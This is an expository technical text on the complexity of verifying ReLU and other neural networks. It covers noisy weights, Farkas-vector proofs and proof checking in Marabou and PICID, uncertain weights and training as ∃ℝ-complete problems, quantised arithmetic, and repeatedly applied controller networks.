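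At width 1, the problem is easy. Each layer then applies a monotone function to a single number, so the network is monotone too. With L hidden layers, it has at most 2L + 2 linear pieces, and an algorithm can list them all. For widths 2 and 3 with inputs from 0 to 1, the complexity is open.

| Fixed | Free to grow | Complexity of REACH |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ReLU nodes | Inputs | In P |
| One hidden layer, number of inputs | Width | In P |
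| One hidden layer, one output | Inputs, width | NP-complete |
| One input, width 1 | Depth | In P |
| One input from 0 to 1, width 2 or 3 | Depth | Open |
| One input from 0 to 1, width 4 | Depth | NP-complete |

### Noise on the weights

All these hardness proofs rely on specially built networks. Soltanalian has shown that adding a little random noise to the weights doesn't remove the hardness unless NP ⊆ BPP. BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3, and few researchers expect it to contain all of NP.

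For small noise, the one-hidden-layer network shows why, by a short calculation that is independent of Soltanalian's proof. Assume that the three variables in each clause are different, which leaves the formula problem NP-complete. Let rᵢ be the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1, so that |xᵢ − 1/2| = 1/2 − rᵢ. If the formula is unsatisfiable, rounding every input to 0 or 1 leaves some clause unsatisfied. Before rounding, the three literals of this clause had the values rᵢ, rⱼ and rₖ, so its penalty was at least 1 − rᵢ − rⱼ − rₖ. Therefore

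y ≤ n/2 − (r₁ + … + rₙ) − (1 − rᵢ − rⱼ − rₖ) ≤ n/2 − 1.

The largest output is n/2 if the formula is satisfiable and at most n/2 − 1 if it is not. We can therefore replace the condition y = n/2 with y ≥ n/2 − 1/2, which leaves a margin of 1/2 on either side.

Now change every weight and bias, including the zero weights, by at most

1/(8(2n + m)(n + 1)).

The effects on the 2n + m hidden nodes and on the output add up to a change in y of less than 1/4 at every input, so the answer to the REACH instance stays the same. For the formula with four variables and three clauses, each weight can change by up to 1/440.

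Suppose an algorithm solved such noisy instances in polynomial time with high probability. To decide whether a formula is satisfiable, we could then build the network, add the noise and run the algorithm. This would solve an NP-complete problem in randomised polynomial time, so NP would be contained in BPP.

The argument for shallow networks does not carry over to the narrow networks of Bournez and colleagues, which have no comparable margin for changes in their weights. In the example above, noise much larger than 2⁻⁹² could swamp the ramps. The argument also does not imply that trained networks are hard to verify. It only rules out the explanation that hard instances exist because someone chose their weights with perfect precision.

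## Proving that no violation exists

One activation pattern is enough to prove that a network is unsafe, but a proof of safety has to rule out every pattern. There are usually far too many to list, so the proof has to rule out many at once. For some networks, even the shortest proof may be extremely long.

### Why some safe networks probably have no short proof

The safety question is coNP-complete because it is the complement of REACH. The network built from a 3-CNF formula is safe exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so a short proof that this network is safe would also be a short proof that no assignment satisfies the formula.

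Isac, Barrett and colleagues note in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) that finding polynomial proofs for all safe instances is equivalent to proving NP = coNP. This applies to proofs of any kind, but only to the hardest instances, and many individual networks have short proofs of safety.

Restricting the inputs rarely makes it easier to prove that no violation exists. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2025), in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that verification is coNP-hard for a general class of input domains. A simple argument, separate from their proof, shows how one reduction can cover many domains. If a network has no biases, multiplying the input by any positive factor multiplies the output by the same factor. So if such a network has a positive output anywhere, it has one in every box or ball around the origin, however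 small.

The one-hidden-layer network for a formula with n variables and m clauses can take this form. As before, assume that the three variables in each clause are different. Replace the constant 1 with an additional input t, so that a negated variable becomes t − x and the penalty for a clause becomes pⱼ = ReLU(t − a − b − c). Then let

f = |x₁ − t/2| + … + |xₙ − t/2| − (p₁ + … + pₘ) − (n − 1)t/2 − (m + 2)(d₁ + … + dₙ),

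where dᵢ = ReLU(−xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − t). For positive t, dᵢ is the distance by which xᵢ lies outside the range from 0 to t, and its large weight means that leaving this range never increases f. If t is zero or negative, f is at most 0. For t = 1, f is 1/2 at a satisfying assignment, and at most −1/2 everywhere if there is none. Deciding whether f ≤ 0 for all allowed inputs is therefore coNP-hard for the whole input space, and for any box or ball with the origin in its interior.

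### Refuting a single pattern

A single activation pattern is easy to refute because of Farkas' lemma, a basic theorem about linear inequalities. Each constraint of a linear program can be written as p = 0 or q ≥ 0, where p and q are linear expressions plus constants. By the lemma, the program has no solution exactly when we can multiply each p by some number and each q by some nonnegative number so that the variables cancel in the sum and leave a negative constant. The list of multipliers is called a Farkas vector.

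A linear program with a Farkas vector has no solution, because at a solution every p would be 0 and every q at least 0, so the sum could not be negative. The other direction of the lemma, that every linear program without a solution has a Farkas vector, is harder to prove.

Farkas vectors can also be short. The multipliers solve a linear program in which the weighted coefficients of each variable add up to 0 and the weighted constants add up to −1. By the earlier argument about vertices, this program has a solution of polynomial bit length. If LP(a) has N variables, the new program has N + 1 equations, so at most N + 1 multipliers need to be nonzero. For the robustness question about ACAS Xu, at most 311 of the 616 constraints need a nonzero multiplier.

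Every pattern of a safe network therefore has a short refutation, and a proof of safety is long only if it needs many cases.

### Three cases for eight patterns

The three-node network, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1/2) and y = h₃ − h₁, never outputs more than 1/2. If outputs of at least 3/4 are forbidden, all eight patterns therefore fail. The triangle relaxation cannot prove this without a split, because it allows y to be exactly 3/4. But three cases are enough:

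| Case | Patterns | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₃ off | 0 0 0, 0 1 0, 1 0 0, 1 1 0 | y = −h₁ ≤ 0 |
| h₃ on, h₂ off | 0 0 1, 1 0 1 | y = −1/2 |
| h₃ on, h₂ on | 0 1 1, 1 1 1 | y = x₁ + x₂ − 3/2 ≤ 1/2 |

These cases are the leaves of a proof tree, which splits first on the third node and then, if that node is on, on the second. Each leaf has a Farkas vector. For the last one, every multiplier is 1:

| Constraint | Where it comes from | Multiplier |
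|---|---|---|
| h₃ − h₁ − y = 0 | Output node | 1 |
| h₁ + h₂ − 1/2 − h₃ = 0 | Third node on | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 1 − h₂ = 0 | Second node on | 1 |
| 1 − x₁ ≥ 0 | Input specification | 1 |
| 1 − x₂ ≥ 0 | Input specification | 1 |
| y − 3/4 ≥ 0 | Output specification | 1 |

All variables cancel, and the constants add up to −1/2 − 1 + 1 + 1 − 3/4 = −1/4. Any solution would make this sum at least 0, so no solution exists. The vector uses no constraint that depends on the first node's bit, so it rules out both 0 1 1 and 1 1 1.

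### A safe network with an enormous proof tree

Proof trees are sometimes exponentially large even when there is a simple reason why the network is safe. The following example adapts an idea from Jeroslow's *Trivial Integer Programs Unsolvable by Branch-and-Bound* (1974). Let n be odd, let all inputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to n/2, and let

y = |x₁ − 1/2| + … + |xₙ − 1/2|,

with two ReLU nodes for each absolute value. Outputs of at least n/2 − 1/4 are forbidden.

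The network is safe. Since y is convex, it is largest at a vertex of the input region, where at most one input lies strictly between 0 and 1. The inputs add up to n/2, which is not an integer, so one input must be 1/2 and contribute nothing. So the largest output is (n − 1)/2, which is below the threshold.

A proof tree with triangle relaxations at its leaves cannot use this argument. Before either of the two nodes for xᵢ is split, the relaxation allows |xᵢ − 1/2| to be 1/2 for every xᵢ from 0 to 1. Splitting one of them only determines whether xᵢ is above or below 1/2, and the absolute value can still be 1/2 at xᵢ = 1 or xᵢ = 0. As long as the splits put fewer than n/2 inputs above 1/2 and fewer than n/2 below, the unsplit inputs can make up the required sum, and the relaxation allows y = n/2. So except where the splits force an input to be exactly 1/2, every branch has to split at least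 (n + 1)/2 inputs.

The tree therefore has at least 2^((n+1)/2) leaves. For 101 inputs and 202 ReLU nodes, this is about 2.3 × 10¹⁵. Tightening the bounds after each split saves at most one level. This lower bound holds whether or not NP equals coNP, but it applies only to this kind of proof.

### How a verifier produces a proof tree

In 2022, Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou, a verifier built around the simplex method. They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that could prove its UNSAT answers. Their proof tree has an inner node for every split the verifier made and a leaf for every case it ruled out.

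The verifier needs little extra computation to produce the Farkas vectors. The simplex method derives new equations only by adding multiples of the original ones, so Marabou records the multipliers. When a derived equation contradicts the bounds on its variables, Marabou stores that equation's multipliers in the leaf.

A leaf stores multipliers only for the equations. In the example, adding the three equations gives

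x₁ + x₂ − 3/2 − y = 0.

With x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1 and y ≥ 3/4, the left side is at most −1/4, so it cannot be 0. The proof checker can compute the bounds' multipliers from the signs of the coefficients, so the leaf needs only the vector (1, 1, 1).

Verifiers derive thousands of tighter bounds during a search, and most are not used in the final contradiction. Storing a separate proof for each would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues keep two vectors per variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. When a new bound depends on earlier ones, the verifier combines their vectors so that the result refers only to the original equations and bounds. For instance, the third equation gives h₂ ≤ 1, with the vector (0, 0, 1). The first two equations together give y = h₂ − 1/2, so y ≤ 1/2. The vector for this bound is (1, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1).

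### Lemmas

Some bounds follow from the shape of ReLU rather than from linear equations. For example, if z ≤ 1, then ReLU(z) ≤ 1, whether the node is on or off. The proof stores each such step as a lemma containing a Farkas vector for the old bound, the rule the verifier applied, and the new bound.

Lemmas can make the tree smaller. In the example, the second node has z = x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≤ 1, so the lemma h₂ ≤ 1 holds before any split. If the third node is on, then y = h₂ − 1/2 ≤ 1/2, and the second split is unnecessary. The proof then consists of one lemma and two leaves.

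The proof checker works through the tree as follows:

1. It confirms that the root matches the network and the two specifications.
2. At each split, it confirms that the branches are the on and off cases of one ReLU node, and updates the equations and bounds.
3. For each lemma, it checks the Farkas vector and confirms that the rule is on an agreed list.
4. At each leaf, it combines the equations and confirms that the bounds make the result negative.

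Checking the proof takes time polynomial in the combined length of the query and the proof, but the proof may be exponentially longer than the query. The checker doesn't have to choose splits, run the simplex method or do any division.

### When rounding spoils the answer or only the proof

Marabou computes with floating-point numbers, so it may rule out a case that contains a violation and wrongly answer UNSAT. No Farkas vector exists for that case, so an exact checker will reject the proof. Rounding can also produce an invalid vector for a case that really is impossible, which makes the proof invalid even though the answer is correct.

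Suppose that rounding changes the vector (1, 1, 1) in the example to (0.999, 1, 1). The variables h₁ and h₃ no longer cancel, but the bounds h₁ ≤ 1 and h₃ ≥ 0 limit the damage. If outputs are forbidden from a threshold T upwards, the left side of the combined equation is at most 0.501 − 0.999T:

| Threshold T | Is the network safe? | Upper limit with the rounded vector | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
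| 3/4 | Yes | About −0.248 | Accepted |
| 1/2 + 10⁻⁹ | Yes | About 0.0015 | Rejected |
| 1/2 | No, (1, 1) is a violation | 0.0015 | Rejected |

An imperfect vector can still pass if the contradiction has some margin. An accurate vector would have passed in the second row, but no vector could pass in the third.

A failed check does not show which kind of error occurred, so Isac and colleagues pass the failed leaf to cvc5, a general-purpose logic solver that computes exactly. Such solvers are too slow for whole networks, but a single leaf is usually much simpler.

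They tested this on 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which Marabou classified 113 as UNSAT. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per query. Only 77 leaves failed the check, and 97 of the 113 proofs passed completely. For each of the 77, cvc5 confirmed in under 20 seconds that the case was impossible, so the UNSAT answers were correct despite rounding errors in the proofs. Producing proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them took about a third as long as solving the queries.

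### Removing unnecessary lemmas

The verifier adds each lemma as soon as it derives it, whether or not the proof will need it. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, work backwards from each refuted leaf to find the lemmas that the proof depends on. A leaf depends only on the bounds that its Farkas vector uses. If a lemma supplied one of these bounds, they examine the lemma's own vector in the same way. Any lemma they don't reach can be removed.

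The algorithm then removes more lemmas by using the margin in each contradiction. In the proof with two leaves, the lemma h₂ ≤ 1 gives a total of −0.25. If the query had already included the weaker bound h₂ ≤ 1.2, the total without the lemma would be −0.05, which is still negative, so the contradiction would hold without the lemma. The algorithm tries the lemmas with the smallest effect on the total first, which removes as many as possible from each vector.

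Four of their six benchmarks show the range of results. The size is the average number of Farkas vectors, counting both leaves and lemmas, for queries that all compared versions solved:

| Benchmark | Size before | Size after | Checking time before | Checking time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 s | 7.8 s |
| Handwritten digits | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |
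| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |
| Wine classification | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |

For the handwritten digits, finding a proof took 1,278 seconds on average, and checking it took longer before the minimisation. Afterwards, checking was much faster than finding. The extra work increased the time to solve an ACAS Xu query from 266 to 295 seconds.

Memory was often the tighter limit. With 16 GB, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries. Deleting the lemmas that no leaf depended on prevented all of these failures. It raised the number of UNSAT answers with a proof from 82 to 107, although 29 queries now ran out of time.

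### Learning from refuted cases

A Farkas vector also shows which splits caused a contradiction. Suppose the verifier splits the example's first node before the other two. With the first node on, it refutes three cases using the vectors from before, none of which depend on the first node's bit. It can therefore record three clauses that hold everywhere:

- The third node is on.
- The third node is off or the second node is on.
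- The third node is off or the second node is off.

No pattern satisfies all three. The verifier can stop without examining the case where the first node is off, and needs three leaves instead of six.

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that learns such clauses from its own proofs. The verifier gives the on/off bits to CaDiCaL, a solver for Boolean formulas, and uses Marabou for the linear programs. It writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for logic solvers, so Carcara, an independent program, can check them with exact arithmetic.

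With a limit of 90 minutes per query, PICID found 95 UNSAT answers for ACAS Xu, compared with 82 for a version of Marabou that produces proofs in the same format. PICID found 110 when run on 16 cores. On the queries that every tested method solved, UNSAT answers took PICID 226 seconds on average and Marabou 522.

If a Farkas vector fails Marabou's own test, PICID marks the step as a hole, a claim without a proof. On a benchmark of control systems, holes exposed a wrong answer where PICID reported UNSAT but Marabou had found a violation. The holes in PICID's proof narrowed down where the error could have occurred. Carcara rejected two other proofs from this benchmark. Across all benchmarks, Isac and colleagues report valid proofs in more than 99% of cases.

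Verifiers that produce detailed proofs are still slower. NeuralSAT is faster, but it uses approximations that are harder to turn into detailed proofs. It returned 135 UNSAT answers for ACAS Xu. Its checker confirmed 58 of them, another 22 checks ran out of time or memory, and the remaining 55 answers had no proof. NeuralSAT's proofs also leave more work to the checker, which repeatedly calls an optimisation solver that itself uses floating-point numbers.

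### Proving the proof checker correct

A proof checker is much simpler than a verifier, but it can also contain errors. Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents a new one written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover and exact arithmetic.

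Researchers have proved in Imandra that if the checker accepts a Farkas vector, the linear program has no solution. This is the easy direction of Farkas' lemma. The hard direction guarantees that such a vector exists whenever the linear program has no solution, but the checker does not need it to reject false proofs. They also proved that the on and off cases of a ReLU node cover all possibilities and that all eight of Marabou's lemma rules are correct. They have not yet combined these results into a proof that the network is safe whenever the checker accepts a complete tree.

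The stronger guarantee made checking about 2,000 times slower. On 90 queries about robot navigation, the new checker took about 106 seconds per proof on average, compared with 0.05 seconds for the original. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data structures they chose to make the checker easier to verify.

Even an error-free checker cannot detect mistakes made before the proof begins. Marabou first simplifies each query, and neither its own proofs nor those of PICID cover this step.

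## Problems the argument does not cover

An activation pattern works as a certificate because it turns a REACH instance into a linear program of polynomial size. This assumes that the weights are known, the activations are piecewise linear, the specifications are linear, the arithmetic is exact, and the instance lists every layer. Dropping an assumption can make the problem much harder than NP or even undecidable, though in some cases another certificate still works.

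### Unknown weights

In REACH, the weights are constants and only the node values are unknown, so each term in a weighted sum is a constant times an unknown. If the weights are unknown too, the terms become products of two unknowns.

Take a network with the input x = 1 and two identity nodes,

v = p · x and y = q · v,

where p and q can be any numbers from 1/2 to 2. The output is y = pq, and we forbid y = 1. The weights p = 1/2 and q = 2 give a violation, and so do p = 2 and q = 1/2. Their average, p = q = 5/4, gives y = 25/16, which is permitted. The violating weights therefore do not form a convex set, so no linear program describes them. An activation pattern can't help, because the network has no ReLU nodes.

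Listing the weights in the certificate may not work either. If p must also equal q + 1, then pq = 1 becomes q² + q = 1. The only positive solution is q = (√5 − 1)/2, so the only violation has irrational weights.

Such problems belong to the class ∃ℝ, pronounced "exists R". Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, define it through sentences of the form ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ F, where F combines polynomial equations and inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". A problem is in ∃ℝ if a polynomial-time algorithm can translate each instance into such a sentence that is true over the reals exactly when the answer is yes. The difference from linear real arithmetic is that F may multiply variables with each other. The example becomes

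∃p ∃q (pq = 1 ∧ p = q + 1 ∧ 1/2 ≤ p ≤ 2 ∧ 1/2 ≤ q ≤ 2).

∃ℝ contains NP, because the condition u = 0 ∨ u = 1 makes a real variable Boolean. ∃ℝ is itself contained in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody has proved that any two of these classes differ, but Schaefer and colleagues write that most researchers consider NP = ∃ℝ unlikely. Solutions to problems in ∃ℝ can be irrational or, as with the chain of squarings, far too long to write down.

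Wurm proves that verification with uncertain weights is ∃ℝ-complete, even if every node is an identity node. The question is whether some weights within given ranges and some allowed input together produce a forbidden output. If the weights are known, a linear program is enough to verify the same networks.

His proof starts from systems of equations with variables between 1/2 and 2, in which every equation has the form a + b = c or ab = 1. These two forms are enough to express multiplication. For example,

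1/a − 1/(a + 1) = 1/(a² + a),

so additions and inversions lead from a to a², and ab is half of (a + b)² − a² − b². Keeping all values in range takes some additional scaling.

The network has the input 1 and one node per variable, with value v_a = a, where a is the unknown weight on the edge from the input. The output specification can state v_a + v_b = v_c directly. For an equation ab = 1, the network uses a new weight q on two edges:

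m = q · v_a and o = q · 1.

The output specification then requires o = v_b and m = 1. The first condition makes q equal to b, and the second becomes ab = 1.

Networks reuse weights this way, for instance in convolutional layers. Wurm leaves open whether the problem remains ∃ℝ-hard if each uncertain weight appears on only one edge and has an independent range. He also leaves open the case of a single uncertain weight.

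Radiation, attacks on a computer's memory and imprecise storage on analog chips can make weights uncertain. The problem stays ∃ℝ-complete even when the weights' ranges shrink in proportion to any fixed power of 1/P, where P is the number of weights, so better hardware does not make the worst case easier. Wurm concludes that mixed-integer linear programs of polynomial size cannot express the problem unless NP = ∃ℝ.

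The problem is again in NP if each weight can take only finitely many values, such as those produced by flipping one stored bit. The certificate can then list the weights along with the activation pattern, and the checker solves LP(a) as before.

### Training

In training, the inputs are known data points and the weights are unknown. The decision problem is whether a network of a given shape has weights that keep its total error on the data below a given limit. This problem is also ∃ℝ-complete, for both ReLU and identity nodes.

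*Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is existsR-Complete* proves that training is existsR-complete even for ReLU networks with two inputs and two outputs, on data with only 13 different labels. The problem remains existsR-complete when the network has to fit the data exactly. Some instances with rational data can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights.

A short calculation shows why the second output matters. With one hidden layer and one output, the network computes

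y = c₁ ReLU(z₁) + … + cₛ ReLU(zₛ),

where each zⱼ is a weighted sum of the inputs with unknown weights. Fixing an activation pattern for every data point still leaves products of cⱼ and the weights in zⱼ. But k · ReLU(z) = ReLU(kz) for every positive k, so we can move the size of cⱼ into the hidden node and leave only 1, −1 or 0 in front. If the certificate lists these signs as well as the patterns, an exact fit is a solution of a linear program, and the problem is in NP.

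With two outputs, each hidden node has two outgoing weights. Moving one inside the node still leaves an unknown factor on the other, so the products of unknowns remain.

### Activations without linear pieces

In verification, the weights are known and the inputs are unknown. Wurm (2023), in *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks*, shows that REACH is NP-complete for piecewise linear activations with rational coefficients, apart from linear ones, and ∃ℝ-complete for every nonlinear polynomial activation.

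Polynomial activations are so powerful because they let a network multiply. Squaring nodes can do this with the same formula for ab as before. Cubic nodes can compute squares, since

(z + 1)³ − z³ = 3z² + 3z + 1,

and subtracting 3z + 1 leaves 3z². Differences of this kind reduce any polynomial of higher degree to a quadratic one. The network can then evaluate a system of polynomial equations, and the output specification requires every result to be 0.

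The sigmoid function eᶻ/(eᶻ + 1) and the related function tanh involve exponentials, not just polynomials. Tarski found an algorithm that decides every sentence about the reals with addition and multiplication. The question of whether such an algorithm exists with the exponential function added has been open since the 1950s. Isac and colleagues prove that this question is equivalent to whether verification is decidable for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU nodes.

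NLReLU, which outputs ln(ReLU(z) + 1), illustrates the connection. For numbers a, b and c that are at least 1, nodes with the weighted sums a − 1, b − 1 and c − 1 output ln a, ln b and ln c. The linear condition ln a + ln b = ln c then forces c = ab, and ln a = t forces a = eᵗ, so linear specifications can express both multiplication and exponentials. REACH allows only "there exists" quantifiers, but by a known theorem, every formula in Tarski's theory with exponentials is equivalent to one that uses only those quantifiers.

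Macintyre and Wilkie showed in 1996 that the theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. Even then, verification could be extremely slow.

A similar result holds for training. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* shows that training with any activation function is equivalent to the existential theory of the reals extended by that function. For sigmoid nodes, this extension again involves the exponential function.

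| Activation | Verification (unknown inputs) | Training (unknown weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | In P | ∃ℝ-complete |
| ReLU | NP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Nonlinear polynomial | ∃ℝ-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Sigmoid | ∃ℝ-hard, decidability open | ∃ℝ-hard, decidability open |

Verification with smooth activations becomes much easier if we accept a tolerance. Bournez and colleagues require the answer to be yes if some allowed input has an output within δ of the forbidden region, and no if every output is more than 2δ away. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable.

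The certificate is an input. For δ = 0.04, the checker computes the output to within 0.01 and accepts if the result is within 0.06 of the forbidden region. In a clear yes case, the computed distance for a suitable input is at most 0.05, and in a clear no case it is above 0.07 for every input. The input can be short because rounding it changes the output only slightly. If each layer magnifies an error by at most K, L layers magnify it by at most Kᴸ, so the input needs about L · log₂ K additional bits.

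Bournez and colleagues prove that this version is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid and most other common smooth activations, even with six nodes per layer. A verifier may then report a violation in a safe network, as with rounding tolerances.

### Euclidean distance

The maximum norm describes a neighbourhood of x̄ with 2n linear inequalities. The Manhattan norm needs only one more if we add a variable tᵢ for each coordinate:

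tᵢ ≥ xᵢ − x̄ᵢ, tᵢ ≥ x̄ᵢ − xᵢ, t₁ + … + tₙ ≤ δ.

A Euclidean ball, (x₁ − x̄₁)² + … + (xₙ − x̄ₙ)² ≤ δ², has a curved boundary, so no finite set of linear inequalities describes it in two or more dimensions. Once the activation pattern is fixed, the checker has to find the point in a polyhedron nearest to x̄ and compare its distance with δ. Finding that point is a convex quadratic program, because the constraints are linear and the squared distance is a convex quadratic.

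REACH with one such ball is still in NP, provided that x̄ and δ are rational and the other constraints are not strict. The constraints that are tight at the feasible point nearest x̄ define a flat set, and this point is the foot of the perpendicular from x̄ to that set. It therefore solves a system of linear equations with rational coefficients, so by Cramer's rule it has polynomial bit length. This point is the certificate, and the checker runs the network on it and compares its squared distance from x̄ with δ².

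In the three-node network from earlier, outputs of at least 1/4 are forbidden, and the violations form the triangle with corners (3/4, 1), (1, 3/4) and (1, 1). For x̄ = (1/2, 1/2), the input (7/8, 7/8) is a nearest violation in all three norms:

| Norm | Distance from (1/2, 1/2) to (7/8, 7/8) |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 3/8 |
| Euclidean | √(9/32), about 0.53 |
| Manhattan | 3/4 |

The Euclidean distance is irrational, but the input and the squared distance are rational, which is all the checker needs.

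This calculation does not extend to every norm. For a positive integer p, the p-norm is the p-th root of |x₁|ᵖ + … + |xₙ|ᵖ, so p = 2 gives the Euclidean norm. With p = 3, the point nearest to the origin on the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 1 satisfies x₂ = √2 · x₁, so it has an irrational coordinate. Other arguments might still give a short certificate.

Wurm proves a result for all these norms, but for distances *greater* than δ. The earlier question of whether all inputs that lead to a given set of outputs lie close together is coNP-complete for every fixed positive integer p. A violation is a pair of inputs more than δ apart. The pairs that fit two given activation patterns form a polyhedron. Distance is convex, so if it has a maximum on the polyhedron and the polyhedron has a vertex, some vertex attains that maximum and serves as a short certificate. If the distance is unbounded, the certificate gives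 a direction in which the distance grows.

The proof needs p to be an integer. For a fraction such as p = 3/2, the checker would have to compare sums of roots, the same obstacle as with irrational weights.

A nonlinear distance complicates the argument less than unknown weights do, because it adds only one nonlinear condition to an otherwise linear problem. Unknown weights create products of unknowns inside the network, and later layers can multiply those products again.

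### Arithmetic with a limited number of digits

LP(a) describes a network that computes exactly. A real processor rounds, so its output can jump even when no ReLU node switches. Suppose a format contains only multiples of 1/4 and the processor rounds down. A node that computes ReLU(x/2) then gives:

| x | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact output | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
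| Rounded output | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The node is linear in exact arithmetic, but rounding makes it a step function. The linear program for the pattern 1 is therefore wrong for the rounded network.

The violating input works as a certificate instead of the activation pattern. If the weights are already in a fixed format, each input coordinate takes no more bits than a weight, so the 2017 certificate works here unchanged. The checker only has to run the network on that input with the processor's rounding rules.

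Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, study the complexity of verification when the instance also specifies the format's width, meaning its number of digits. They consider linear specifications, which are the usual inequalities, and bit-vector specifications, which can also refer to individual bits, for example to require that two numbers agree in every binary place.

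| Network and format | Linear specifications | Bit-vector specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already in the format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rational weights, fixed-point format of given width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational weights, floating-point format with constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational weights, any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

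NEXPTIME is the exponential counterpart of NP, where certificates can be exponentially long and the checker can take exponential time.

The PSPACE-hardness result comes from *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020), which concludes that quantised networks are harder to verify than networks with real arithmetic. Alsmann and colleagues object that the added hardness comes from the richer specifications, not quantisation. But the first row of their table shows that bit-vector specifications are not enough; the instance must also give the width in binary. A width of one million takes only 20 bits to write, but each input coordinate then has a million bits, exponentially more than the notation for the width.

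Such long numbers can record a long computation. If several of them are written one below the other, each column contains one bit from every number. A column can represent a computer's memory at one moment, and the next column its memory one step later. Bitwise operations compare bits only within a column, but the network can double a number, which shifts its bits by one place and lines up each step with the next. The numbers can thus describe an exponentially long computation that uses only polynomial memory, which is what PSPACE-hardness requires. The published proof instead uses Boolean formulas with any number of alternating quantifiers. Problems in Σ₂P, such as trigger detection, allow only two blocks of quantifiers.

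The proof that fixed-point verification is in PSPACE reuses the activation pattern. The algorithm guesses the pattern and then reads all inputs and outputs from the last bit to the first. It stores only the pattern, the current bit position, the carries and some information about rounding, so it never has to store a number in full. At the end, it checks the signs against the pattern.

This is harder with floating-point numbers. To add two of them, the processor first shifts one until their exponents agree, and the algorithm has to store all the bits in between. A constant exponent width limits the shift. Alsmann and colleagues leave open whether the problem is in PSPACE when the exponent width is not constant.

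Their proof for linear specifications has a gap when the width of the number format is written in binary. They argue that a violation of polynomial length exists because linear programs have short solutions. But suppose the input specification is x = 1/3 and the format has a million binary places. The only allowed input is then 1/3 rounded to a million places, and writing it down takes every one of them. The theorem about linear programs bounds the length of 1/3, not the length of its rounded version. The result could still be true, since a certificate could describe the input as "1/3, rounded". The checker would then need a fast way to run the network on such descriptions, which the proof does not provide. The binary width is necessary for the jump to PSPACE, but the claim that linear specifications prevent that jump needs a better proof.

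### Networks applied repeatedly

A network that controls a vehicle runs many times, and each output affects the next input. In the simplest model, the output is the next input, so T steps give N(N(…N(x)…)). The problem is to decide whether some starting point reaches a forbidden region within T steps.

We can answer a question about running a network for up to T steps by stacking copies of the network. If it has s ReLU nodes, the activation pattern for T steps has sT bits, so a network with 300 ReLU nodes that runs 100 times needs 30,000 bits. The checker can solve one linear program for each number of steps up to T.

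Whether this pattern is short depends on how the instance states T. In unary, with one stroke per step, the pattern's length is polynomial in the length of the instance. In binary, the pattern can be exponentially longer than the instance. Bournez and colleagues determine the complexity for networks with four nodes per layer:

| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity |
|---|---|
| T in unary | NP-complete |
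| T in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| None | Undecidable |

The binary version is not in NP, because NEXPTIME is known to be larger than NP. ∃ℝ-complete and PSPACE-complete problems are widely believed to be outside NP, but no one has proved it.

The proof builds a network that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a head that moves along an unlimited tape. Four numbers between 0 and 1 describe the machine:

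- The tape to the left of the head, in base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3.
- The machine's current state, followed by the rest of the tape in the same code.
- Temporary results.
- A flag that is 0 as long as every digit the head has read is valid.

Moving the head multiplies one tape number by 4 to remove its first digit and divides the other by 4 to make room for a new digit.

The flag is needed because a starting region such as a box also contains numbers that do not encode a tape. To test a digit, the network multiplies the tape number by 4 and applies

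E(x) = ReLU(3 − x − ReLU(5 − 2x − ReLU(2 − x + ReLU(1 − x)))).

For x between 0 and 4, E(x) is 0 exactly when 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 or 3 ≤ x ≤ 4. For instance, E(1.5) = 0 and E(2.5) = 0.5. The flag keeps the largest error so far, so once positive, it never returns to 0. The forbidden region requires a flag of 0, which excludes every run that has read an invalid digit.

Without a limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable whether a run ever reaches the forbidden region, even when the starting point is fixed and there is no input to guess. A program can confirm a violation by running the network until it occurs, but no program can confirm safety whenever the network is safe.

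*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) had already proved that reachability is undecidable for ReLU controllers with integer weights and a single starting point. The proof uses networks with either three inputs and outputs and six hidden layers, or only one hidden layer.

These constructions depend on exact arithmetic over many steps. Each shift of the tape multiplies an error by 4, so after k steps the error can be 4ᵏ times as large. Bournez and colleagues suspect that the binary and unlimited versions become easier for networks that never increase the distance between two points, because such networks cannot magnify small differences into new digits.
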